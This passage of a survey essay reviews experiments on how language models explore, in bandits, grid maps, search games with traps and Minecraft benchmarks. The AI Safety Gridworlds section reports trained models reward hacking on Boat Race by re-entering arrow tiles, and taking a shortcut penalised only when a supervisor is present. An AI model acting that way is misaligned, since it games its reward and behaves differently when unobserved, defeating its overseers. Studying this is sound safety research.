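Helpful labels matched the rewards. For misleading labels, Austin and colleagues swapped the names of the best and worst arms. They also used three scenarios: a plain bandit problem, a farmer choosing fields, and a website recommending clothes to a user in a known climate. The prompt, adapted from the one that had worked for GPT-4, included a summarised history, the number of rounds, and a statement that each arm's average reward was unknown.

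The score is *normalised regret*, which is 0 for a player who always chooses the best arm and 1 for a player who always chooses the worst. UCB1 scores 0.15. It tries each arm once, which adds 25 to its regret for the middle arm and 50 for the worst, and then stays with the best. Its total regret of 75 is 15% of the 500 that a player would get by choosing the worst arm ten times.

The differences were largest in the clothing scenario:

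| Labels (clothing scenario) | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Rank, helpful | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Rank, misleading | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| World knowledge, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| World knowledge, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Praise or criticism, helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Praise or criticism, misleading | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

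When the arms were labelled with random strings, Qwen3-32B explored about as well as UCB1. It did better with helpful rank labels because it chose the best arm immediately, without testing the others. When the rank labels were misleading, following them raised its regret to 0.90. OLMo's regret was 1.00 because it chose the arm labelled "Highest Reward" in every round of all ten runs.

The model could have checked the "Highest Reward" label with little loss of reward, even if it had good reason to believe it. Trying all three arms loses 0.15 whether or not the labels are right. Trusting the labels without checking loses nothing if they are right and 1 if they are swapped, so trust is the better policy only if the chance of a swap is below 15%. A model with strong reasons for confidence might accept that risk, but the prompt contained no evidence that the labels were right.

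Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB1 in many conditions and did badly mainly with misleading world-knowledge labels for clothes. In one run, the user lived in a cold climate and wanted a shirt. The tank top would have given a reward of 75, but the model never tried it, reasoning that it was "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. It went back to the flannel shirt even after seeing that it gave 25, because flannel suited the climate. This would be sensible in a real shop, but in the test the model used general knowledge to rule out an option it could have tried in one round.

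The sign of the rewards also had a large effect. Austin and colleagues changed the three rewards to −25, −50 and −75, which left the differences between the arms unchanged. With misleading rank labels for clothes, Qwen3-32B's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38. To isolate the cause, they forced the model to begin with the arm that had the most attractive label, set that arm's reward to values between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched. Qwen3-32B and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was below zero. Gemini showed this effect only with the world-knowledge labels for clothes.

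A model that has seen only one arm can't know that a reward of 25 is low, but it may treat a negative reward as a bad result. Although this is a reasonable guess about rewards in general, it means the model's willingness to explore depends partly on where the tester happens to put zero.

Warnings in the prompt reduced regret by very different amounts. With misleading rank labels for clothes, a warning that labels might be misleading lowered Qwen3-32B's regret only from 0.90 to 0.78, but adding an instruction to explore lowered it to 0.19. For Gemini with misleading world-knowledge labels, the warning alone lowered regret from 0.56 to 0.18. Telling a model to explore can increase regret when the labels are right. Qwen3-32B's regret with helpful rank labels rose from 0.01 to about 0.17. The instruction also defeats part of the test's purpose, which is to measure whether the model explores when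 needed without being told.

Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences in these figures mean little, but a change from 0.01 to 0.90 is far too large to be chance. The comparison between models is less secure because Austin and colleagues limited Qwen3-32B and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning, roughly a short paragraph, and set no limit for Gemini. Gemini's better results may come from longer reasoning rather than a better model. Gemini also had an easy problem. With five arms and misleading rank labels, its regret in the plain bandit scenario rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the five arms on average.

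In most realistic tasks, the options have meaningful and mostly accurate names, so a model can score well with hardly any exploration. Random labels remove this help, and misleading labels show how much the model relies on it.

### Comparisons with people

People are a useful comparison because a perfect algorithm is a demanding standard, and a model might fall short of it in the same way that people do. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had 46 people play 100 games each and gave a text version of the same game to a wide range of models.

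The game has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and green 10%, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then must name the one biased towards red. In each round, up to three buttons may be unavailable. The presses earn no reward, so this isn't a true bandit problem. It tests how well a player gathers information, but not whether the player will give up reward to get it.

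The best policy is to always press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one. If it shows green, its odds of being biased fall to a fifth, and the player can switch to another button. A player who followed this policy and reasoned perfectly about the results would name the right button in 67.8% of games.

Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall into two parts. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the evidence the player had collected. The loss from sampling, or poor choice of buttons, is 67.8% minus that rate. The loss from inference, or poor use of the evidence, is that rate minus the player's actual success rate.

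People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Eight reasoning models, set to reason at length, lost an average of 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference. Both groups were therefore right in about 60% of games, and their success rates alone would not have shown that the people chose better buttons while the models made better use of what they saw.

Longer reasoning reduced the models' inference loss by 10.9 points on average and their sampling loss by only 3.0. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because at the high setting gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used more tokens on each choice of button (about 8,000 to 12,000) than on the final answer (2,000 to 5,000). Unlike the human players, the models could also waste rounds by choosing unavailable buttons, but inference still improved more than sampling when Guiomar and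 colleagues left out the games in which this happened.

At least one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no statistically significant difference from people in how much it lost through sampling, which was 2.8 points. The study tested only models from 2025 or earlier and used one version of the game, with the same four buttons and odds throughout.

Across all 36 combinations of model and reasoning setting, success was almost perfectly correlated with inference loss (−0.99) and less closely with sampling loss (−0.70). Single-turn questions that measure inference from written histories would therefore rank these models in nearly the same order as the interactive test. For the best models, however, inference loss was small, and most of their loss came from sampling.

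*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) used a real bandit problem, in which a space explorer looks for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 each played 200 runs of 100 rounds per condition. In one version, both planets had gold 25% of the time. People in an earlier study had split their choices about evenly on such a problem. With the least random output setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. Averages over all the runs can hide this, because the models favored X in some runs and Y in others.

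The two planets were equally good, so sticking to one did not reduce the models' reward, but it does show how little they responded to bad results. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets after only 3% of their unsuccessful trips, even though most trips were unsuccessful and the models had little evidence about the other planet.

When Planet X had gold 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds and came close to the best possible reward. But they almost always started with X, so the better option was the one they already favoured, as in the two-machine version of TextBandit. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of exploration. Making the output more random didn't produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini-2.5 switched planets after about half of its unsuccessful trips, and its average reward fell from 74 to 50.

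The models in this experiment had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. Reasoning helped a lot in the button game, so these results probably understate how well the same models could do if they were allowed to reason before answering.

### What a bandit leaves out

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Harris and Slivkins tested GPT-5.2 on written histories instead of full games, and Flash Lite is a lightweight model. None of the studies had a leading model of late 2026 play a full bandit game, so the failure rates they report are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. GPT-5-mini's perfect score on simple histories and Flash Lite's results with random labels suggest that plain bandits with few arms may no longer be very difficult. It is less clear whether stronger models would test an option that seems bad based on their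 general knowledge.

Bandit problems are attractive mainly because they isolate the choice between exploring and exploiting. *Exploration with Foundation Models* attributes this to the absence of state transitions. Pulling an arm changes what the player knows but not which arms are available, so the player can return to a neglected arm in the next round. In a maze, a wrong turn changes which squares the player can reach next, and going back takes extra moves.

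Bandits also require no planning over several steps. The player can always learn about an arm by pulling it once, whereas a player in a larger environment may have to find a key before learning what is behind a door. The player also gets a complete list of actions at the start, so it doesn't have to discover which actions are possible or what they do.

The history of a bandit game is unusually simple to summarize. When the order of the results doesn't matter, the player needs only each arm's average reward and number of pulls. The test harness can easily supply these, as it did in GPT-4's one successful configuration. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that in more complex environments, working out what such a summary should contain may itself be a hard problem.

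## Experiments with grid maps and limited search

On a grid map, a player choosing between exploring and exploiting also has to track its position, remember where it has been and plan routes. Checking a far corner takes several moves, and a player that forgets which corners it has checked will waste moves checking them again.

### How a grid test works

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) uses a typical design. The map is a block of text, 19 by 21 characters. W is a wall, a dot is a free square, R is the robot, g is the goal and a question mark is a square not yet seen. On each turn, the model gets the map as revealed so far, with a note of its last move, and answers up, right, down or left. The program then moves the robot and reveals the 5-by-5 block of squares around it, which stays visible from then on. If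 the model tries to move into a wall, the robot stays put and the program reports an invalid move. An episode lasts at most 400 moves, about one per square.

The model has one of two tasks. In exploration, it has to reveal the whole map, and its score is the share of squares revealed. In navigation, it knows the goal's position from the start but has to find its way there.

What the program shows the model on each turn affects which skills the test measures. Because the program redraws the map every turn, the model hardly has to remember where it has been. A program that described only the current square would also test memory. Showing the whole map would remove the need to explore. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this, partly because even leading models had backtracked needlessly on partly visible grids. *Exploration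 with Foundation Models* compared known and hidden goal locations on a 5-by-5 grid. GPT-4 and other models of its time went almost straight to the goal when they knew its location, but kept returning to squares they had already visited when it was hidden.

Sandfuchs and colleagues tested nine models on three maps, with 13 runs each. These are some of the exploration results without worked examples in the prompt:

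| Player | Easy map revealed | Medium map revealed | Hard map revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 16% | 16% |
| Random moves | 54% | 46% | 36% |

Llama did worse than a random player because it got stuck. Several of the weaker models tended to move up and right, so they could stay stuck for over 100 moves in a corner with walls above and to the right. A random player soon leaves such a corner.

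In navigation, GPT-5 reached the goal every time. It averaged 26, 48 and 32 moves on the three maps, where the shortest routes were 26, 25 and 24 moves. That comparison is harsh because only a player who could see the whole map would know the shortest route. A program that replans its route whenever more of the map appears would have been a fairer standard, but Sandfuchs and colleagues did not include one. Each difficulty level had only one map, which may explain why GPT-5-mini never reached the goal on the medium map but always did on the hard one.

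### Separating exploration errors from exploitation errors

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell poor exploration from poor exploitation on a grid map using only the model's moves.

The experiments place a set of linked subtasks on a partly visible map. To complete a subtask, the model has to be on its square after completing its prerequisites. Some subtasks need all of their prerequisites and others need only one. If the model finds subtask B before its prerequisite A, it has to find A and then return to B. When it reaches a subtask, it is told which others are directly linked to it, but not where they are. The subtasks have random names such as "D7UX", so general knowledge doesn't help. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the model is given the rules from the start, but it isn't told that its total number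 of moves is limited to three times the number of open squares.

Park and colleagues call a subtask *pending* if the model has found it and can now complete it by going back. What counts as a useful destination depends on the situation:

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is pending | Unvisited squares | Exploration error |
| The final goal is pending | The goal | Exploitation error |
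| Other subtasks are pending, and no unvisited squares remain | The pending subtasks | Exploitation error |
| Other subtasks are pending, and unvisited squares remain | Both kinds | Both errors |

Completing a subtask or entering a new square always counts as progress. Any other move is an error if it brings the model no closer to any useful destination. This rule alone misses some wasted moves. A model in a long corridor with unvisited squares beyond both ends could walk back and forth forever without making an error, because every step brings it closer to one of those squares.

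The *stale score* catches this. It applies when there are several useful destinations, and it starts again from zero after any progress. It adds up the closed loops in the model's path, the visits to each square beyond the second, and the crossings between each pair of neighbouring squares beyond the second. Two are free because checking a dead end means going in and coming out again. A move that raises the score is an error. In the corridor, this gives:

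| Move | Position | Stale score | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Middle | 0 | |
| 1 | Left | 0 | No |
| 2 | Middle | 0 | No |
| 3 | Right | 0 | No |
| 4 | Middle (third visit) | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Left | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | Middle | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | Right | 5 | Yes |

The method doesn't require the tester to know the model's plan or choose a single right strategy, but it is lenient. A model that always walks to the farthest unvisited square may make no errors, even though it explores inefficiently.

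On a logarithmic scale, exploration error accounted for 95% of the variation in success rates across 13 models, while exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. This follows partly from the design, since a model can't complete subtasks it hasn't found. A model that finds little also has few chances to make exploitation errors, so it can have both a low exploitation error and a low success rate.

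Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time, so their success rates were identical, but they moved differently. In the second half of an episode, Opus tended to head straight for known targets, while Gemini passed through more unvisited squares on the way. The value of this extra exploration depends on what remains to be found.

Park and colleagues also added a short summary to each turn, listing the squares visited, the reachable squares not yet visited, and the subtasks ready to complete. The model could have worked all of this out from earlier messages.

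| Model | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Moves in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 with summary | 93% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 52% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with summary | 89% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

Much of what the measure counts as exploration error therefore seems to come from poor record-keeping. A model's plan may be to visit new squares, but it can still lose track of which squares are new.

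Newer models also differ in how often they revisit places they have already searched. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), a model has to move a small window over a mostly hidden canvas. Keeping a map of the canvas reduced repeat visits, while unstructured notes didn't stop models from looping over the same areas. Claude Fable 5 searched thoroughly and rarely went back, but GPT-5.6 Terra had a revisit rate of 46% on the second level, even with a map.

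Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separated exploration from exploitation differently. After each episode, a program calculates the highest reward achievable using only what the model has discovered. The *exploration gap* is the best possible reward overall minus this figure. The *exploitation gap* is this figure minus what the model earned. The two gaps add up to the regret.

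Suppose the best possible reward is 15. In one episode, the model earns 9, the most it can with what it knows. Its regret is 6, all of it from missing knowledge. In the next episode, it tries a new path and earns only 3, but discovers a route worth 12. Its regret rises to 12, so reward alone would make the episode look like a failure, but the exploration gap falls from 6 to 3 because the model now knows a better route.

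In the main experiment, models moved between rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points and could collect three per episode. The layout stayed the same between episodes, and the prompt told the models to gather information. On a scale where the best possible reward is 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with a regret of 0.38 and o1-mini with 0.43. Most of Claude's regret came from its exploration gap (0.29, with an exploitation gap of 0.09), while most of o1-mini's came from its exploitation gap (0.38, with an exploration gap of 0.06). Although o1-mini earned less, it explored better, seeing 88% of the rooms over all episodes, compared with 58% for Claude and 69% for a random walker.

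Grams and colleagues found that models with higher MMLU-Pro scores had smaller exploration gaps, though all these models are old. A multiple-choice score can therefore help predict exploration across models of very different strength, but it is much less useful for comparing two strong models that explore in different ways.

The method works only where someone can calculate perfect exploitation, which is feasible for a task with a few rooms and three balls but rarely for a realistic one.

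### Three search games with traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the navigation and keeps the limited search. In each of its three games, a model gets a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best result it finds divided by the best possible result. Low results along the way don't reduce the score, so the model has no reason to avoid risky queries. Each game has a trap, an early result that looks promising but leads to little improvement.

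**HillSearch** uses a hidden curve over the numbers from 0 to 10. The model names a number and learns the curve's height there. In the main version, seven decoy hills are at most 5 high, and one narrow hill near 1.3 is 20 high. A model that settles on the best decoy scores about 0.25. The baseline, a program of a few lines, uses 80% of its queries on random points spread evenly over the range and the rest near the best point found.

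In **TreeSearch**, the model searches a tree of 772 points with hidden rewards and can query only points next to those it has already seen. Three of the six branches at the root are traps. Their rewards start at 2 and rise by 1 per step for six steps, then by 1 every fourth step, along paths about 40 steps long. Rewards in the good branches start at 1 but rise by 4 per step, up to 45, so a good branch is ahead by the second step, 5 to 3. A player who looked two steps into all six branches and then followed a good one to its end would need only 22 queries. The baseline picks its next point at random, weighted towards points that follow a high reward.

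**MaxSatSearch** has 15 switches and 120 hidden conditions. With each query, the model sets all the switches and learns how many conditions it has met. Eighty of the conditions are copies of one "gold" condition, which requires four specific switches to be set correctly. The score can't exceed 0.33 unless the gold condition is met. The other conditions don't involve those four switches, so meeting more of them gives no clue to the gold one. A random setting meets the gold condition one time in 16. The baseline tries random settings for half of its queries, then changes one switch at a time in the best setting found.

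With 36 queries, the average scores included these:

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Simple baseline | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

No model beat the baseline in any of the games. Larger models weren't always better, as Qwen3-4B, a small open model, outperformed GPT-5 on TreeSearch. Reasoning didn't help GPT-5-mini. JafariRaviz and colleagues ran the full GPT-5 only at its minimal reasoning setting, so the results are weak evidence of what it could do with more reasoning, and even weaker evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

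Extra queries helped the models less than they helped the baselines. With 48 queries, GPT-5 rose only to 0.63 on TreeSearch and fell to 0.72 on HillSearch, though with around 40 runs per score, the drop could be due to chance. In one failed HillSearch episode, Qwen2.5-7B spread its first six queries over the range and placed the other 42 near decoys. *ESI-Bench* (2026), where a model moves through scenes and handles objects, found a similar limit. Gemini 3.1 improved quickly between 5 and 15 steps, barely improved after 30, and got slightly worse after 40.

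The baselines have an advantage that the scores don't show, because their designers knew that early results would mislead and chose rules that keep exploring. In many real searches, a promising start is worth following, but these models knew their budget and would have lost nothing by exploring. In TreeSearch, two queries per branch would have exposed the trap.

### Parallel threads and summaries

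JafariRaviz and colleagues tried two remedies. The first splits the query budget among separate runs and keeps the best result. For example, the model gets four runs of 12 queries each instead of one run of 48, and in each run it has no information from the others.

With the 48-query budget split across four threads, GPT-5's score on TreeSearch rose from 0.63 to 0.94, and GPT-5-nano's rose from 0.69 to 0.96. The split shouldn't help an ideal player, because a single player with all 48 queries could ask the same questions as four separate players and would also see all the answers.

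Simple arithmetic can account for much of this. Suppose a model picks one of the six branches at random and follows it to the end. With one run, it has an even chance of choosing a good branch and scoring 1. Otherwise it uses most of its queries in a trap and scores about 0.36, so its average is roughly 0.7. With four runs, the chance that at least one starts in a good branch is 15/16, and 12 queries are just enough to reach the end of a good branch, so the average rises to about 0.95. The threads help by forcing the model to start again, which it should have done by itself, rather than by making it better at exploring.

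JafariRaviz and colleagues give a general condition for such gains. If a run with x queries succeeds with probability q(x), splitting the queries among p runs helps when

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x).

If a full run succeeds 30% of the time and a half-length run 20%, two independent half-length runs succeed at least once in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of cases. If q(x) grows as a power of x with an exponent below 1, splitting the budget provably helps up to a certain budget and not beyond it. Splitting also helps less when a model already explores well. With four threads, GPT-5 improved only slightly on HillSearch (0.72 to 0.75) and did slightly worse on MaxSatSearch (0.78 to 0.76).

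The second remedy replaces the history with a summary several times during a run. For HillSearch, the summary lists all the points tried in order and the largest gaps between them, and includes a question about whether the search is stuck near a local peak. JafariRaviz and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B. With six summaries in 48 queries, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.80 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.60 on MaxSatSearch.

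Like the summaries in the grid test, the list of unexplored gaps gives the model no new facts. But it saves memory and also practically specifies where to look next, so some of the improvement is due to the harness.

Asking the same question twice is always a waste in these games, but it can be necessary when results are noisy, and a model can then repeat measurements too often or too rarely. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulated a laboratory with a limited number of measurements, where a high reading may mean a good candidate or just luck. Three of the five models used most of their measurements to re-test candidates. On a computer-generated set of candidates, another model relied too much on single readings, and every model made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy. Giving the over-cautious models a list of untried candidates reduced their re-testing, and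 two of them then chose much better on real protein data.

### Training in the AI Safety Gridworlds

In the games above, the reward matches what the tester wants. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine small environments for studying safety problems, and in some of them the reward differs from what the tester wants. Each environment has a reward that the player sees and a hidden performance score that also reflects safety.

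In one grid map, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and each step loses the player 1 point. Pushing the box down is quickest but leaves it stuck in a corner. Pushing it sideways takes longer but lets the player put it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the quick route earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, because the stuck box incurs a 10-point penalty. The slower route earns 43 on both.

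In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these environments into text and trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. They used a form of reinforcement learning that samples four attempts from the same start and makes the more rewarding ones more likely.

One of the four is Boat Race, a circular track with arrow tiles. The designers want the player to complete laps, and it earns points for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. But it can also earn points by stepping back off a tile and entering it again, which the trained models learned to do. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a visible reward of about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0.

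Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to the models' early competence. A player that starts out knowing nothing tries many things by accident, but a language model can read the map and go straight for the nearest reward, so all its attempts look alike. If none of the four attempts includes a lap, training has no lap to reinforce. In another grid, where a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, the models likewise took the shortcut early on and kept taking it.

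Several standard fixes failed. Neither judging individual steps instead of whole attempts nor providing a longer history made a difference. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome. A small bonus for varied output had no useful effect on the failures, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

Lack of exploration may not be the whole explanation, however. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model without this training, completed laps. It scored 48 on the hidden measure, but its visible reward was 24, barely more than the 22 from going back and forth. Even if the trained models had tried laps, they would have gained little visible reward by switching. In the supervisor grid, the shortcut earns more reward when no one is watching, so better exploration would not teach a model to avoid it.

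A third grid shows failed exploration more clearly because its visible reward and hidden score are the same. The player has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently failing to distinguish it from the goal, since both end the episode. The player also loses a point for each step, so ending quickly scored better than a long, aimless walk. In one training run, a 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal, but the other runs didn't find it reliably.

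A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a grid with a tile that may switch the player off, the safe choice is to walk over the tile instead of disabling it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked over the tile and got a high safety score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

### What control over difficulty buys

Artificial maps are attractive mainly because a tester can change one feature and leave the rest alone. JafariRaviz and colleagues made HillSearch harder by narrowing the highest hill, and MaxSatSearch harder by adding switches to the gold condition. Park and colleagues kept the map at 8 by 8 squares and added subtasks, which raised GPT-4.1's exploration error and lowered its exploitation error. In a software repair task, it would be hard to make the search harder without also changing the code that the model has to understand.

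Testers can also generate new maps without limit, so a model can't succeed by remembering the answers. *Agentick* (2026) has 37 kinds of grid task at four levels of difficulty, and each level sets the ranges from which a program draws a new layout. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) varies the size of the map, the density of objects and the share of hidden features. Because the tester knows the whole map, a program can often calculate the best possible result, which helps show whether a low score is due to a hard problem or a poor player.

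This control comes from removing features that matter in other tasks, such as meaningful names. When Park and colleagues replaced the random names with steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%, with more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors. Each rate comes from 20 runs, so GPT-4.1 went from three successes to nine, and the gain could be partly luck. Even so, models ranked on meaningless codes may rank differently when names carry information.

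Text maps are also hard to read, because a model has to work out from rows of characters which square lies above which. One of the models that Çağatan and Zhao trained sometimes copied the map wrongly in its reasoning, and GPT-5-mini walked into lava after misjudging which column it was in. Leike and colleagues argue that a system that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. This argument is less convincing when the failure comes from misreading the map, a problem that a model might not have with files or web pages.

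Models also explore poorly outside grids. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave models 100 steps to explore three text environments without any task, and found that they missed much of what was there.

Many of these tests forbid the tools that a model would normally use. Sandfuchs and colleagues banned code, although a short program can keep a map and find the nearest unexplored square. The ban makes sense for studying how a model chooses its moves, but a model that gets lost on a 19-by-21 map without code may explore a building very well if it can write such a program.

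## Experiments in Minecraft and text-based worlds

Minecraft poses the same search problem as a grid map, but in three dimensions and on a much larger scale. Each game takes place in a newly generated world of blocks, and the player sees only the surfaces in its line of sight. The most valuable materials lie deep underground. The player needs tools to collect them and has to make those tools from other materials, so almost every goal depends on several earlier ones.

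### From wood to a diamond pickaxe

A typical goal is to make a diamond pickaxe, starting with nothing:

| Step | What the player needs | What the player may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | Bare hands | Where the nearest trees are |
| Make a crafting table, sticks and a wooden pickaxe | Wood | The recipes |
| Dig up stone, then make a stone pickaxe and a furnace | Wooden pickaxe | That a wooden pickaxe can't collect iron |
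| Find iron ore | Stone pickaxe | Where the ore is, though caves often expose it |
| Smelt the ore and make an iron pickaxe | Furnace and fuel | That the ore needs smelting, and the recipe |
| Find three diamonds | Iron pickaxe | Where they are, usually behind solid rock |
| Make the diamond pickaxe | Diamonds and sticks | The recipe |

Minecraft's recipes and tool requirements are the same in every world, so a player who has read about the game may already know them. But the positions of iron and diamonds vary, so a player who knows every recipe and the best depth for diamonds still has to dig around to find one.

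### How testers score the game

MineDojo, a collection of Minecraft tasks from 2022, set a distant goal for AI of starting empty-handed in a new world and defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. In 2023, Voyager used GPT-4 to write short programs that controlled the player, and saved the useful ones in a library of skills. SmartPlay (2023) combined Minecraft with five other games, including a two-armed bandit. Plancraft (2024) used only Minecraft's crafting tasks and included some items that the model could not make, to test whether it would identify these as impossible.

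Testers have to decide what the model sees, how it acts and what counts as success. The model may see screenshots or a text description. It may press keys and move the mouse, or call prepared skills such as "mine the nearest iron ore". The score may be the share of tasks completed or the share of *milestones* (intermediate goals such as holding an iron pickaxe) reached.

A model can reach many of a task's milestones without completing the task. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models screenshots and tasks with one to four parts, without stating all the steps. For example, a model told to mine a certain block might first have to make a suitable tool. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 78% of the one-part tasks. On four-part tasks, it reached 53% of the milestones but completed only 12% of the tasks. Extra time would probably not have helped much, because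 its successful attempts used an average of 73 of the 1,800 steps allowed.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models. Over all tasks, GPT-5.4 reached slightly more milestones than GPT-5.2 (43% against 42%) but completed fewer tasks (18% against 21%), though differences this small could be due to chance.

### Tools that see through rock

Four copies of Gemini 4 Argon, a Google DeepMind model, have now achieved MineDojo's goal. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how each copy controlled one player by writing programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. The agents received no strategy or prepared skills. They defeated the dragon after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

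The agents sometimes gathered information cleverly. To reach the dragon, a player has to find an underground stronghold. An item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest one when thrown. One agent threw two of them from different places and calculated where their paths crossed. The point it calculated was 43 metres from the room it needed, in a stronghold over a kilometre from the team's base.

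The run is much weaker evidence that the agents can search for materials. Faldor and colleagues point out that Mineflayer gives the agents data on the exact blocks around them, including those behind solid rock. A program can therefore look up a nearby diamond instead of searching for it. This was also a single run on the Easy setting.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tools help. In one condition, the model and its tools could use only what the player had recently seen or touched. In the other, they could use information about every block within roughly 64 blocks of the player, even those behind rock, as standard tools do. Each run lasted up to an hour of game time. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs in the first condition and 76% to 94% in the second.

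Further conditions showed what made the difference. These are the results for one of the three models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| What the model and its tools could use | Runs that reached a diamond |
|---|---|
| Only what the player had seen or touched | 32% |
| The same, with twice as much time | 46% |
| The same, but the tools could also use hidden blocks | 80% |
| The same, but model and tools could "see" through rock | 86% |
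| All nearby blocks, as with standard tools | 90% |

In the third condition, the model could neither see hidden blocks nor ask about them, but its tools could still go straight to them. In 737 of 851 calls, a tunnelling tool returned the position of a target before breaking any blocks. Limiting what the model sees is therefore not enough to make Minecraft a test of search if its tools can still locate hidden blocks.

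Yi and colleagues also ran stages of the game separately, giving the model everything it needed at the start. In stages with no hidden target, DeepSeek succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts without access to hidden blocks and 149 of 150 with it. In stages with a hidden target, it succeeded in 41 of 150 without access and 125 of 150 with it.

The search was hard but feasible. People with the same tools and the same limited information completed the diamond stage in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 for DeepSeek. The strongest model in the experiment, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a diamond in 72% of full runs without access to hidden blocks. It usually failed to get the next material, obsidian, which it obtained in 12% of runs without access and 82% with access.

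These results are good evidence about exploration because the models already had the relevant knowledge. Their instructions included the depths where each ore occurs and a recommended digging pattern. However, Yi and colleagues didn't test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which might search better.

### When vision and control get in the way

A model that plays Minecraft through screenshots and keystrokes can fail for reasons unrelated to exploration. It may not recognise the ore in front of it, or may walk into lava while trying to turn around.

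Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCraft*, tested the same models with three interfaces. The first used screenshots, keyboard and mouse. "Basic tools" replaced these with text descriptions and commands such as mining a block. "Macro tools" added automatic routines for finding a path, collecting materials and fighting the dragon, and could also use hidden blocks. The tasks were eight stages of the normal game, each with the necessary supplies, and 20 maps made by players, including mazes, puzzles and obstacle courses. These are the average scores out of 100:

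| Interface | Game while the model thinks | Claude Opus 5.5, stages | Claude Opus 5.5, maps | GPT-6 Astra, stages | GPT-6 Astra, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and keys | Runs | 30.3 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| Screenshots and keys | Pauses | 38.4 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| Basic tools | Runs | 51.2 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 20.5 |
| Basic tools | Pauses | 81.0 | 31.1 | 75.7 | 20.0 |
| Macro tools | Runs | 98.9 | 39.6 | 80.6 | 20.9 |
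| Macro tools | Pauses | 94.1 | 40.2 | 87.2 | 25.4 |

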